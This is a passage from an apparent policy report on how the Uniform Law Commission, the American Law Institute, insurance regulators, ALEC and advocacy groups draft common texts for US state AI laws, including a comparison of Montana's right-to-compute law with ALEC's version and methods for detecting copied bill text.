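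Each July the full commission reads the drafts line by line and debates them. An act must go through at least two of these annual meetings. Each state then casts one vote, and approval requires a majority of the states present and at least twenty states. The ULC's bylaws require at least two years of drafting. The Virginia commissioners value the time donated to each project at $1 million to $2 million. The ULC spends about $1.8 million a year on studying and drafting all its acts, a tenth of what the House drafting office requested for fiscal 2026.

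The vote produces a uniform act, which has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Commissioners then try to persuade their own legislatures to do so. They don't always succeed. In 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a uniform act on relocating easements, and one on health-care decisions failed in the legislature. The ULC also writes "model acts" for subjects where the text can achieve most of its purpose even if some states change it or ignore it.

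In Pennsylvania, a uniform act on debt collection lawsuits will probably need changes to satisfy a legal aid group in Philadelphia, according to *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) by Stradley Ronon, a law firm where the commission's president is a partner. Such changes can win the votes to pass an act, but they make it less uniform.

Some states enact far more of the ULC's work than others. North Dakota has enacted 183 uniform and model acts, California 119, New York 86 and Georgia 84, according to the Nebraska Commission on Uniform State Laws' *2025 Annual Report to the Nebraska State Legislature* (2025). These counts seem to include revisions and amendments, so the number of separate subjects is smaller. New York's total is the second-lowest of any state, which suggests that it is less likely than most to replace its own AI act with a uniform one.

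### The AI committee

In July 2023 the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) announced a committee to study state governments' use of AI. The committee's charge, in the ULC's *New Study and Drafting Committees* (2023), identifies as a problem that governments buy most of their AI tools from private vendors, under contracts that keep the data and algorithms from the public. The committee was to consider an act on procurement, audits, disclosure of what a tool can do, bias, and appeals by people harmed by a decision.

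This left out almost everything that state legislators have since fought over, such as companion chatbots and frontier models. The choice was cautious because a state has clear authority over its own purchases. But uniformity also matters less for those purchases, since if Ohio audits its benefits software differently from Indiana, this mainly inconveniences vendors.

The committee's members received two sources at their first meeting "to help educate themselves", according to the Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group that follows the project. In April 2024 they had a short memo, the Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI*. It sorts state and federal measures into procurement rules, procedural safeguards such as impact assessments and human review, and laws for particular settings such as schools and elections. The measures range from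 a New York bill that would have banned government purchases of AI unless a law specifically authorized them to a Florida bill that would have required the state to use AI to match unemployed people with jobs and training. The memo did not recommend drafting an act or propose wording for one.

Two years later, in April 2026, the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* still listed the committee, alongside others on children's online safety, neural data, and the protection of people's names and likenesses. None of the drafting committees listed in May was about AI in general. One was meant to consider amending an earlier uniform act to cover pornographic deepfakes, but the ULC described it as "not currently active". The ULC gives no reason, though the TAKE IT DOWN Act may have made that project seem less urgent.

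The Uniform Law Commission also has an Automated Technology Liability Committee, whose job is to develop proposals for study or drafting committees, according to the commission's *Other Committees*. It works one stage earlier than the committee on government AI.

The ULC has had the capacity to start other projects. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025) lists new committees on trade secrets, genetic privacy, and child support for parents of children in foster care. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists new committees on deed fraud, pet ownership after divorce, and five other subjects, none of them AI. The four acts the ULC approved in July 2026 were not about AI either.

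The deed fraud project suggests how fast an AI act could move. The ULC announced the committee in February 2026 and put a draft on the agenda for that July (Uniform Law Commission, 2026). If an AI drafting committee started equally quickly in early 2027, its act would still probably not be approved until July 2029 under the two-year rule, and most legislatures would first see it in 2030. States are already passing their own AI laws, including 109 in the first half of 2026.

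Miller's *More AI legislative proposals coming from US states* (2024) reported in October 2024 that no uniform model for AI had emerged. A witness told Kentucky legislators the same thing in June 2025, according to the Kentucky Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2025).

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) is the only finished act in the area. Under it, a company that wants its self-driving vehicles on the road identifies itself as the "automated driving provider" responsible for them. The Commission explains that a state may register an automated vehicle only if the vehicle is associated with such a provider. The act thus uses an existing system, vehicle registration, to get companies to identify themselves. California's frontier AI law leaves unclear who the developer is when two companies train one model. A similar rule would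 avoid this problem wherever a state already controls access to something the companies want, such as government contracts.

In *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, called the act a step in the right direction but complained that it did not stop cities from adding their own rules. The institute guessed that the commission had avoided the issue because it was contentious.

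### Why states enacted one technology act and declined two

The ULC's record with earlier technologies is a better guide to an AI act's chances than its procedure. The ULC approved two acts for the digital economy at its 1999 annual meeting and one on personal data in 2021.

| Act | Approved | States that enacted it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) | 1999 | 49 |
| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) | 1999 | 2 |
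| Uniform Personal Data Protection Act | 2021 | 0 |

The main rule of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is that nobody may deny a contract or signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. The act applies only to people who have agreed to deal electronically, and it doesn't change the rest of contract law. Almost everyone stood to gain from the act. Nebraska enacted it in 2000, within about a year of its completion, but took 30 years to enact the 1956 uniform act on arbitration.

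Congress also gave states a reason to enact the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) without changing its wording. The federal electronic signature law of 2000 applies nationwide, but a state can displace the law's main rule by enacting UETA in its official form. A state that rewrote the act risked preemption. New York is the only state that never enacted UETA, and it has its own statute on electronic signatures.

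UETA has also aged well. It provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. According to its official comments, AI might one day let such programs learn and act autonomously, and courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. A court in 2026 could apply this text to an AI agent that books a flight. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 was much more specific, relying on one cryptographic method and on licensed companies to vouch for people's keys. Few people used the system, and Utah repealed the act in 2006.

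The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) dealt with software licenses, where a gain for one side was often a loss for the other. It would have made many terms enforceable even if buyers saw them only after paying, so long as they could return the product. The American Law Institute, which was working on the project with the Uniform Law Commission (ULC), withdrew before the ULC approved the act. Consumer groups, libraries, many state attorneys general and large corporate software buyers then opposed it in the legislatures. Virginia and Maryland enacted it, but several other states, including Iowa, passed "bomb shelter" laws to protect their residents from contracts that chose the law of a UCITA state. By the time the ULC stopped promoting the act in 2003, the project had made state law less uniform.

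The personal data act's problem was instead that it came late. Virginia enacted its own privacy statute in March 2021, four months before the ULC finished. The uniform act would have let companies use personal data without consent for purposes "compatible" with the reason they collected it, and it gave people no right to have their data deleted. Privacy advocates thought it too weak. Businesses already preparing for California's and Virginia's laws probably saw little benefit in a third approach. Legislators introduced the act in Nebraska, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia in 2022, but none of the bills passed. Several states instead based their privacy laws on Virginia's, as the Kentucky task force heard.

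An AI act could turn out like any of these. A rule that an AI agent's purchase is binding would resemble UETA, and might be unnecessary. Duties to test models or report incidents would divide legislatures much as UCITA did, because they impose costs on developers for the benefit of other people. Any act that arrives in 2030 will also have to compete with statutes that companies have followed for years, which is the problem that defeated the personal data act.

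### The critique of private legislatures

In *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995), law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott gave a general explanation for results like UCITA. They treated the ULC and the American Law Institute as legislatures without voters and asked what kinds of rules such bodies would tend to approve.

Schwartz and Scott argued that members of these bodies lack information. Most are part-time volunteers who can't easily find out how a proposed rule, such as one on software warranties, would affect an industry. They depend on the drafting committee, which in turn depends on whoever comes to its meetings. If one well-organized group comes and its opponents don't, the group can supply the facts and get a rule that suits it. It will want a precise rule, because precision leaves judges little room to take the benefit away. If strong groups oppose each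 other, members can't tell who is right, and a vague standard such as "reasonable" is easiest to approve. Schwartz and Scott also expected these bodies to favor existing law, since members are wary of large reforms whose effects they can't judge.

The ULC's own figures give the argument some support. According to the Virginia commissioners, committees on the Uniform Commercial Code, the ULC's best-known work, regularly have two or three advisors and observers for each commissioner. They present this as a source of expertise, which it surely is. Observers cannot vote, but that doesn't address Schwartz and Scott's concern about control over what the voters know.

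The best reply is that the ULC can only propose laws. Software companies got much of what they wanted in UCITA's text, but 48 states declined to enact it. In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996), Larry Ribstein and Bruce Kobayashi compared state enactments of many uniform acts and found that legislatures tended to adopt them where uniformity was likely to be useful. It is also odd to hold the ULC to a standard that other sources of bills don't meet either. Lobbyists work in ordinary legislatures too, and a California bill that an outside sponsor brings to a legislator in January has not been through two years of public drafts.

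This reply works less well for technical acts that only specialists read. A legislator who would distrust an AI company's bill on audit standards might well trust a uniform act on the same subject, even though the company's lawyers could have supplied most of the committee's information. The other half of the theory, about precision, is harder to apply to AI. California's compute threshold is very precise, yet it came from an ordinary legislature where organized groups fought on both sides. Precision in an AI rule is therefore a reason to ask who wanted the rule, but it doesn't prove capture.

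### Principles that a judge can use directly

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, is best known for its Restatements, which summarize the law judges have made in past cases. In October 2024 it started a project on civil liability for AI. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Mark Geistfeld, the New York University professor who leads the project, said there was not yet enough case law to restate. The ALI therefore chose to write "Principles", which recommend what the law should be.

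The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand, for example, the company that trained its AI model, the robot's manufacturer and the warehouse might each blame the others. Geistfeld listed how to divide responsibility among such parties as one of the hard questions. The ALI writes Principles mainly for legislatures, agencies and private actors, but it can also address them to courts where there is little established law. This project builds on the common law of torts, which judges already apply.

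That gives the ALI a faster route than the ULC has. A judge with the warehouse case could cite the Principles on the day the ALI publishes them, without any legislature acting. But other judges could ignore them, and a state could override them by statute. The Principles also can't create an agency, set a filing deadline or require a license. The ALI may be a better place than a legislature to take a proposal about who pays after an AI accident, but it would be the wrong place for one about testing before release.

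Listed participants in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Also listed are federal appeals judges, state supreme court justices, consumer and privacy advocates, and trial lawyers such as Justin Nelson, who represented authors in a copyright suit against Anthropic. Harvey Perlman, a Nebraska law professor, is on the list and also serves on the ULC's liability committee. Because there are organized interests on both sides, Schwartz and Scott's theory would predict vague standards, which can be checked when the text is final. The institute scheduled a meeting for June 26, 2026, for advisers and members to discuss a draft.

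A smaller body can finish sooner. A committee of the British Columbia Law Institute in Canada spent two years on a report on the same subject, starting more than a year before ChatGPT came out, according to the institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*.

### A bulletin from insurance regulators

The common AI text that spread fastest among the states was a bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which insurance regulators issued without involving legislatures. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, published a draft in July 2023 and adopted it that December. Alaska issued the bulletin about two months later, and roughly half the states had done so by the end of 2025.

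A commissioner can issue a bulletin without a legislative vote because it only explains how existing law applies. The NAIC's model bulletin states that decisions made with AI must still comply with laws on unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices. It calls for each insurer to keep a written program for governing its AI systems, including those bought from vendors, and lists the documents an examiner may want to see. An insurer that can't explain why its software raised premiums in one neighborhood would have trouble answering an examiner's request.

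The bulletin spread quickly because legislatures didn't have to pass it, but for the same reason it can't add penalties or forbid anything that the law already allows. In May 2025 an NAIC working group asked for comments on whether to write a model law, which could do both. Consumer representatives generally supported the idea, while insurers' trade associations generally thought it premature. Each legislature would have to pass a model law, so it would spread much more slowly than the bulletin did.

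Advocates can copy this route only where a regulator already has power over the companies concerned. Every state has had an insurance regulator for generations, with the right to examine insurers' records, but few have anything comparable for AI developers.

### International model rules

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws for countries to enact, and adopted one on automated contracting in July 2024. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes a system's action to the person who used the system to carry it out. However, a seller can't rely on an order, such as one for 10,000 chairs for an office of ten people, if the buyer could not reasonably have expected its automated system to place it and the seller knew or should have known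 that.

The rule is quite close to UETA's because UETA drew on UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. More than 80 countries have laws that follow or draw on the 1996 text. The new model law may spread in the same way, because it helps trade and requires no regulator, but it does little to address the safety of the system that places the order.

The European Law Institute, a private body modeled partly on the ALI, published model rules in 2022 on assessing the impact of algorithms that public authorities use to make decisions. Authorities would have to assess the riskiest systems before using them and let the public comment. The ULC's study committee, which was formed later, covers much the same subject. No government had asked for the model rules, and the EU institutions were already negotiating the AI Act, which has its own, narrower duty for public bodies to assess the effects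 of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. Any legislature, including an American one, can still use the model rules as a starting text on government AI.

### Uniformity while the technology is changing

A uniform act is hard to write and even harder to revise. The Uniform Commercial Code took ten years to draft and another 14 to spread across the country, according to the Nebraska commissioners. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is law in 52 jurisdictions, counting territories, but the ULC had not updated it for 40 years when it appointed a committee to do so in 2025. Any revision has to go back through all those legislatures, and because some will act years after others, the law will be less uniform in the meantime.

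Uniform acts are a bad fit for compute thresholds. If an act takes two years to draft and three more to pass in most states, and the computing used for the largest models grows fourfold each year, those models will use about a thousand times as much by the end (4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024). The act could let an agency set the threshold, but each state would have its own agency, and the numbers would probably differ. It could instead refer to a figure that a federal agency updates, though some state constitutions restrict laws that automatically adopt future federal changes.

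Waiting also has benefits. If the ULC had rushed out a general AI act in 2024, it might well have modeled the act on Colorado's, which the state has since repealed. Thirty states could now be left with the ULC's version. Meanwhile, legislators have produced some uniformity by copying other states' laws, as they did with Virginia's privacy statute. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois already share much of their content. But legislators also copy mistakes, and they don't have a committee with two years to find them.

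The parts of an AI law that would benefit most from the ULC are probably the routine ones that don't depend on how capable models are. The Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act of 2024 is a good example. Companies that plan a large merger must already notify federal agencies, and the act requires those it covers to send the same filing to the state's attorney general at the same time, under the same confidentiality rules. An attorney general may share the filing with counterparts in other states only if those states have also enacted the act, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *Report of the Illinois Delegation to the National Conference of Commissioners* (2024). This gives each state a reason to enact it. Washington and Colorado did so within a year.

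A similar act for AI incident reports could specify what a report contains, who may see it and which states can share it. Each state would keep its own compute threshold and deadline, and could change them without the other states' agreement.

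## Model bills from advocacy groups and companies

An advocacy group or a company can finish a model bill in weeks because no outside body has to approve the text. Finding a legislator to introduce the bill is usually harder.

The group's lawyers often start from a law a state has already enacted and change the parts they dislike. They leave brackets where each state will put its own name and code sections. The group then looks for a legislator who sits on the right committee, has introduced similar bills or already belongs to the group. Official drafters put the text into the state's style, while the group supplies witnesses, talking points and, if opponents object, amendments.

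### How ALEC adopts a text

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has the best-known system for producing model bills. It has more than 2,000 members, according to its guide for legislators, *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026). Companies and associations can join too.

According to ALEC's *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026), only an elected official can introduce a text for ALEC to consider, and only its board of elected officials can give final approval. Before the board decides, one of eleven task forces debates the text and votes on it. Education Week (2012) reported that a legislator and a private-sector member co-chaired each task force, and that the two sectors' votes were counted separately. A text must pass both votes to reach the board, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Companies can therefore block a text, but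 they can't adopt one without the legislators.

A legislator can introduce a text at ALEC that someone else wrote. *TPA Introduces Model Policy on Government Owned Networks* (Savickas, 2024) describes how the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, brought ALEC a text on public broadband. An Indiana state senator introduced it, a subcommittee approved it unanimously, and the full task force took it up the next month.

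ALEC's private members can have a direct interest in a proposal. ALEC's *2010 States & Nation Policy Summit Agenda* (2010) lists an AT&T employee as co-chair of the telecommunications task force for a meeting on a "traffic pumping" resolution. Traffic pumping was a practice by which some rural phone companies ran up the fees that carriers such as AT&T had to pay them. The agenda names a South Dakota representative as the resolution's sponsor but doesn't show who wrote it.

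ALEC's members then take the adopted texts back to their states. Its 2007 bylaws included an instruction for state chairs to work to get model bills introduced, but the 2013 version did not, according to KochDocs' *2013 ALEC Bylaws*. ALEC still helps any legislator who wants to use a text. Its AI toolkit has a fact sheet for each policy, examples from the states and the address of a "Policy Help Desk".

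### ALEC's texts on AI

ALEC's 2024 *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under a state's attorney general. The office would look for rules that hold AI back and for concrete harms that existing law fails to prevent. It could also offer companies "regulatory mitigation", such as reduced fines or time to correct a violation, while they test products.

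Much of ALEC's model bill comes from an act that Utah passed earlier that year, which Morabito uses as the case study. Utah's act also required some businesses to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI, but ALEC's bill has no such general duty.

Official drafters would question several parts of the text. The summary says there will be an inventory of the AI that state agencies use, but the operative provision says only that each agency "may" compile one by the deadline, so an agency could choose not to. The act also expires after one year unless the legislature renews it, while a mitigation agreement can last 12 months and be extended for another 12. If a company signed in the sixth month, the office supervising its test could cease to exist before the agreement ended.

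ALEC adopted three more AI texts in July 2025. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance says in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it drafted one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, and that ALEC's public and private members both voted on it. The act would ban taxes aimed specifically at AI, such as a tax on the computing power used to train a model or a surcharge on chatbot subscriptions.

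It is unclear whether the model bill's ban on AI taxes covers cities. The section that prohibits the taxes doesn't mention local governments. Only the findings do, stating the "sense of this State" that local governments shall not levy such taxes, so a city could argue that the legislature had merely expressed a view. A later legislature could also pass an AI tax and exempt it from the act in the same bill. No state had enacted the text when Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* recommended it, around the start of 2026.

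The second text, the Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act, would confirm that discrimination is illegal even when it is done with software. According to ALEC's summary, it also avoids making developers liable for discrimination they neither intend nor knowingly facilitate. A rejected job applicant could still sue the employer, but would have a harder case against the company that sold the screening software. Colorado's 2024 act took nearly the opposite approach by giving developers their own duties.

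ALEC does support some new duties. In 2026 it approved a text on AI in mental health with a transparency requirement and a liability standard, ALEC reported after its annual meeting in Orlando.

### The Right to Compute Act

The third text from July 2025, ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, would let governments restrict the lawful private use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts call this test strict scrutiny and normally reserve it for laws that burden fundamental rights, such as free speech.

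If a county required people to get a permit before running a powerful AI model on their own servers, it would normally need only a rational reason for the rule. Under the act, it would have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect the public.

Compute thresholds are one target of these laws. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes these laws, write that California's vetoed frontier AI bill, SB 1047, moved toward an infringement by regulating models according to their scale. A duty to report incidents is less clearly an infringement, because a developer can file a report without changing how it uses its computers.

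Montana's right-to-compute law, SB 212, came before ALEC's nearly identical model bill. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced SB 212 on January 24, 2025, and the governor signed it on April 16, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). ALEC's members voted on their version three months later, and ALEC says in its toolkit that Montana's act "helped inspire" the model. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* suggests the opposite order by describing Montana's law as "nearly identical to model legislation drafted by" ALEC.

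In principle ALEC could have passed Montana an early draft, but the wording makes that unlikely. Montana's legislators changed the bill after Zolnikov introduced it, and ALEC's text has their changes:

| Point | Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced | Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), as enacted | ALEC's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest the government must show | Compelling, and "in public health or safety" | Compelling | Compelling |
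| Fees listed among "government actions" | Yes | No | No |
| Duty when AI controls critical infrastructure | Be able to disable the AI and return to human control | Write a risk management policy | None |

ALEC's text also refers in several places to "sections 1 through 7", which is the correct range for Montana's act, but ALEC's opening section gives the range as 1 through 9. Whoever adapted Montana's act evidently cut one section, moved another and didn't update all the cross-references.

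The idea for the law still came from an advocacy group, but a local one. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, it was the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana that has Zolnikov on its board. Zolnikov had earlier sponsored a law protecting cryptocurrency mining, and the same outlet's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces the right-to-compute movement to campaigns over cryptography and cryptocurrency.

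### How the safeguard shrank

The original Montana bill required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a dam, to be able to switch the AI off and return control to people within a reasonable time. They also had to test a plan for operating without it.

The enacted version requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the operator writes after it starts using the system. The act sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for ignoring the requirement.

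Even that duty may cover very little. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase the act never defines. The phrase and a long list of exceptions, such as calculators, spam filters and spreadsheets, closely resemble those in Colorado's 2024 act, which defines a consequential decision as one about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. If a court gave the phrase Colorado's meaning, the duty would not cover software that opens a dam's floodgates, because opening them isn't a decision about any of those matters. But a court might well prefer the ordinary meaning, under which opening a floodgate is consequential.

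The section also directs operators to consider the "ISO/IEC 4200" standard on artificial intelligence. The correct number is ISO/IEC 42001, as ISO 4200 covers steel tubes. The mistake is probably harmless because operators may use any recognized framework.

ALEC removed the duty altogether. Its text still lists risk management policies for AI-run critical infrastructure as an example of a compelling interest, so a state could impose the duty in a separate law. But a legislator who introduced ALEC's text unchanged would be proposing Montana's right without its safeguard. Barkley and Chinault, who support these laws, describe such safeguards as part of the leading versions.

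### The act in other states

By late 2026 Montana still appeared to be the only state with a right-to-compute law.

New Hampshire came closest to being the second state to enact a right-to-compute statute. Its legislators had rejected a constitutional amendment, CACR 6, in 2025. An amendment would have bound future legislatures, but a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute or make an exception to it. The statute therefore mainly restrains agencies, counties and cities.

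Representative Keith Ammon then sponsored HB 1124, an ordinary bill. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop* reported that it mirrored ALEC's text, and NH Journal's *AI Freedom vs Government Control* reported that it mirrored Montana's law. Both were right, because ALEC's text and Montana's law are so similar. New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows that the bill also had a local addition, which based the right partly on the state constitution's protection of privacy.

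Ammon had plenty of help. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, put Ammon on a panel with someone from the Abundance Institute. On the day of the House hearing, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, testified for the bill, as it describes in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, submitted comments the same day in *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026). When a Senate committee held its hearing on the bill in April, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) urged senators to pass it. (ALEC Action is ALEC's affiliate for supporting particular bills.)

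A New Hampshire House committee voted 15–0 for HB1124, and the House passed it by voice vote. But the Senate committee voted 5–0 to send it to "interim study", and the Senate agreed on May 14 (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124*, 2026). The bill did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). Of the 108 people who submitted positions on it, 96 were opposed (Cornerstone Action, *HB1124*, 2026). People who submit positions are a poor sample of the public, but the figures suggest that the bill had more support from organizations than from residents.

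Ohio's version, HB 392, draws more on Montana's than on ALEC's. Its sponsors introduced it on July 7, 2025, the week before ALEC's meeting, and it includes a duty on critical infrastructure. A committee approved an amended version in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The full House had not voted on it by August, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the year.

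The Palmetto Promise Institute, a think tank, promoted South Carolina's bill, which had been introduced but had not advanced when Barkley and Chinault wrote in spring 2026. A 2025 Idaho bill had a similar aim but different text. It would have prohibited regulation that targets AI, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025), and it died in committee.

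Gizmodo reported that critics warn these laws could mostly benefit large companies by limiting how states and cities regulate AI projects such as data centers. Supporters talk about home servers and startups, but the text gives data centers the same protection. It lets governments act against "common law nuisances" from data centers, which would cover noise, but it doesn't mention their effect on electricity prices. A city that restricted a data center because of electricity prices would have to persuade a judge that the interest was compelling.

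### Groups that want more regulation

Civil rights and AI safety groups write model bills too, though none of them has a membership of legislators like ALEC's.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published its Online Civil Rights Act, a federal model bill, in December 2023. It would ban discrimination by algorithms and require companies to have their systems evaluated for harm before and after deployment. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 covers much of the same ground. The Lawyers' Committee endorsed Markey's bill, but Congress has not passed it.

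The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit from Washington State, works mainly with state legislators. Its model bills for the 2026 sessions covered narrower subjects, such as chatbots that talk to children and what developers must disclose about their training data. It is easier to find sponsors for these bills because a legislator can explain a chatbot bill to parents briefly.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) proposed a much larger bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined permits for AI development, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers. The center offered to explain the text to congressional offices and adapt portions of it for them.

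No member of Congress introduced the act as a whole, and the center closed in 2025 after running out of money. The act's breadth probably hurt its chances, because a member who liked the liability rules would also have had to defend permits and emergency powers, and several committees could have claimed jurisdiction over the bill. The center seems to have seen the value of smaller steps, because later in 2024 it supported a set of AI bills from the House science committee and asked Congress to authorize a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed.

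Current frontier-safety groups more often write bills for a particular legislator. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two of the sponsors of California's SB 53, worked on a bill that already had an author, so they could change the text as opponents raised objections. Fathom, a nonprofit that wants independent organizations to verify AI systems, sponsored California's SB 813 in 2025. That bill would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body certified their models. It stalled, but a commission is now studying the same general idea under Virginia's HB 797.

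### The draft attributed to Workday

Companies can also write model bills without publishing them. In March 2024 Recorded Future News, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported on a draft that it attributed to Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees. The outlet found similar language in bills in at least six states.

The draft required companies that used AI tools for important decisions, such as hiring, to assess those tools for discrimination. Critics focused on a definition that limited this duty to tools that were a "controlling factor" in the decision. If software ranked 500 applicants and a manager chose one of the top ten, the employer could argue that the manager controlled the decision, even though the software had eliminated 490 people.

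Workday had an obvious interest in the wording. A job applicant, Derek Mobley, had sued it in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which the company denies. But Workday had openly supported laws based on impact assessments, saying that workable rules would help people trust AI. It may have sincerely wanted a law while also preferring one it could easily follow.

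### What legislators gain and lose

New Hampshire's 400 representatives earn $100 a year and generally have no personal staff. Few of them could write a bill on AI without help. The group or company behind a model bill can give them a text, an explanation and people to answer questions at a hearing. The Reason Foundation, for example, offers officials free advice on designing AI policy. Without such help, technology bills would come mostly from the few legislators who already know the subject, if they were introduced at all.

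Publishing a model bill also lets other people check it. Anyone can compare ALEC's Right to Compute Act with Montana's and see that the safeguard is missing. The public didn't see the Workday draft until a reporter found it.

The drawback is that a ready-made text tends to determine which options a committee discusses. New Hampshire's legislators were deciding whether to apply strict scrutiny to nearly all restrictions on computing. Some of them might have preferred a narrower bill that protected people who run AI models at home, but nobody had given them one. They could have amended HB 1124, but that takes time and some confidence in drafting, which a legislator who relies on a model bill is likely to lack.

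Well-funded groups can also offer legislators more help, such as sending a witness to every hearing. A legislator may not realize that several organizations supporting a bill have been working together. These problems exist in lobbying generally, but they are worse when the legislator doesn't know who wrote the text.

### What the public can find out

American disclosure rules mostly cover lobbying rather than who wrote a bill. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbyists file quarterly reports listing the issues they worked on, often with bill numbers, and the money involved. They don't have to attach any text they supplied. Someone who writes a bill but never contacts an official doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

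State rules on disclosing who requested a bill vary but are generally similar. Some bills carry a note that an agency or official requested them, but these notes don't identify private groups that request bills. California's committee analyses are more useful than most because they normally name a bill's outside sponsor.

A reader may learn little from Montana's records about who shaped SB 212. The heading of an amendment in the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) lists Jason Mohr as the official drafter and Zolnikov as the requester, but doesn't mention the Frontier Institute. ALEC publishes every text it adopts, which no disclosure law requires, but its Right to Compute Act names no author either. The public knows who drafted the AI tax act because the Taxpayers Protection Alliance announced it.

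Wisconsin discloses more about the origins of its bills than most states do. Its official drafters keep a file on each bill, with the instructions and correspondence they received, and the file becomes public once a legislator introduces the bill. If a lobbyist's draft is in the file, anyone can compare it with the bill. A legislator could still hide the source by retyping the text before sending it to the drafters.

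## How much model text reaches bills and laws

Software can quickly compare a bill with a published model, even when the drafter's files aren't available. The comparison is mainly evidence that the two share text. People use the resulting counts of "copycat" bills to support three claims: that a bill contains copied text, that a legislator introduced the bill because the text was available, and that the text helped the bill become law.

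### How software finds copied text

To measure text reuse, researchers usually split each bill into sentences, use software to score pairs of sentences for similarity, and count a pair as a match if its score reaches a threshold. They then decide how many matching sentences make the whole bill a match.

For the ACLU and Brown University study, Pham and colleagues based the score on the number of characters that one would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other:

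similarity = 1 − (characters inserted + characters deleted) ÷ (total characters in both sentences)

They used a "partial" version of this score, which compares the shorter text with the best-matching part of the longer one, so extra words at either end barely affect the score.

Suppose a model bill contains the sentence "A deployer shall complete an impact assessment before using an automated decision tool." Legislators might change it in these ways:

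| Change | Approximate score | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" becomes "must" | 95% | None |
| "Shall" becomes "shall not" | 95% | Reverses it |
| The sentence ends with "unless the tool costs less than $1 million" | 99% | Exempts most tools |
| "Before using an automated decision tool" moves to the front | 70% | None |

At an 80% threshold, the software would miss the harmless reordering and match the sentence that reverses the duty. Someone still has to read a matching bill to find out whether it does what the model's author wanted.

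Cosine similarity, another common method, ignores word order. It treats each bill as a list of word counts, A and B, and calculates:

similarity = (A<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub> + …) ÷ (√(A<sub>1</sub>² + A<sub>2</sub>² + …) × √(B<sub>1</sub>² + B<sub>2</sub>² + …))

If one bill uses "report" twice and "incident" and "model" once each, and another uses "report" twice, "incident" once and never "model", the score is 5 ÷ (√6 × √5), or about 0.91. Reordering copied words doesn't lower the score. But "the developer may sue the user" and "the user may sue the developer" also get the maximum score of 1, and any two bills on the same subject will share some vocabulary.

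Some newer methods compare meaning. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) tested a trained model by checking whether it gave higher similarity scores to bills that lobbyists had reported working on together. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI policy documents against descriptions of policy goals, so two documents can get similar scores without sharing a sentence. These methods can detect paraphrases, but they will also match bills whose writers had the same idea independently.

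### AI bills and three model texts

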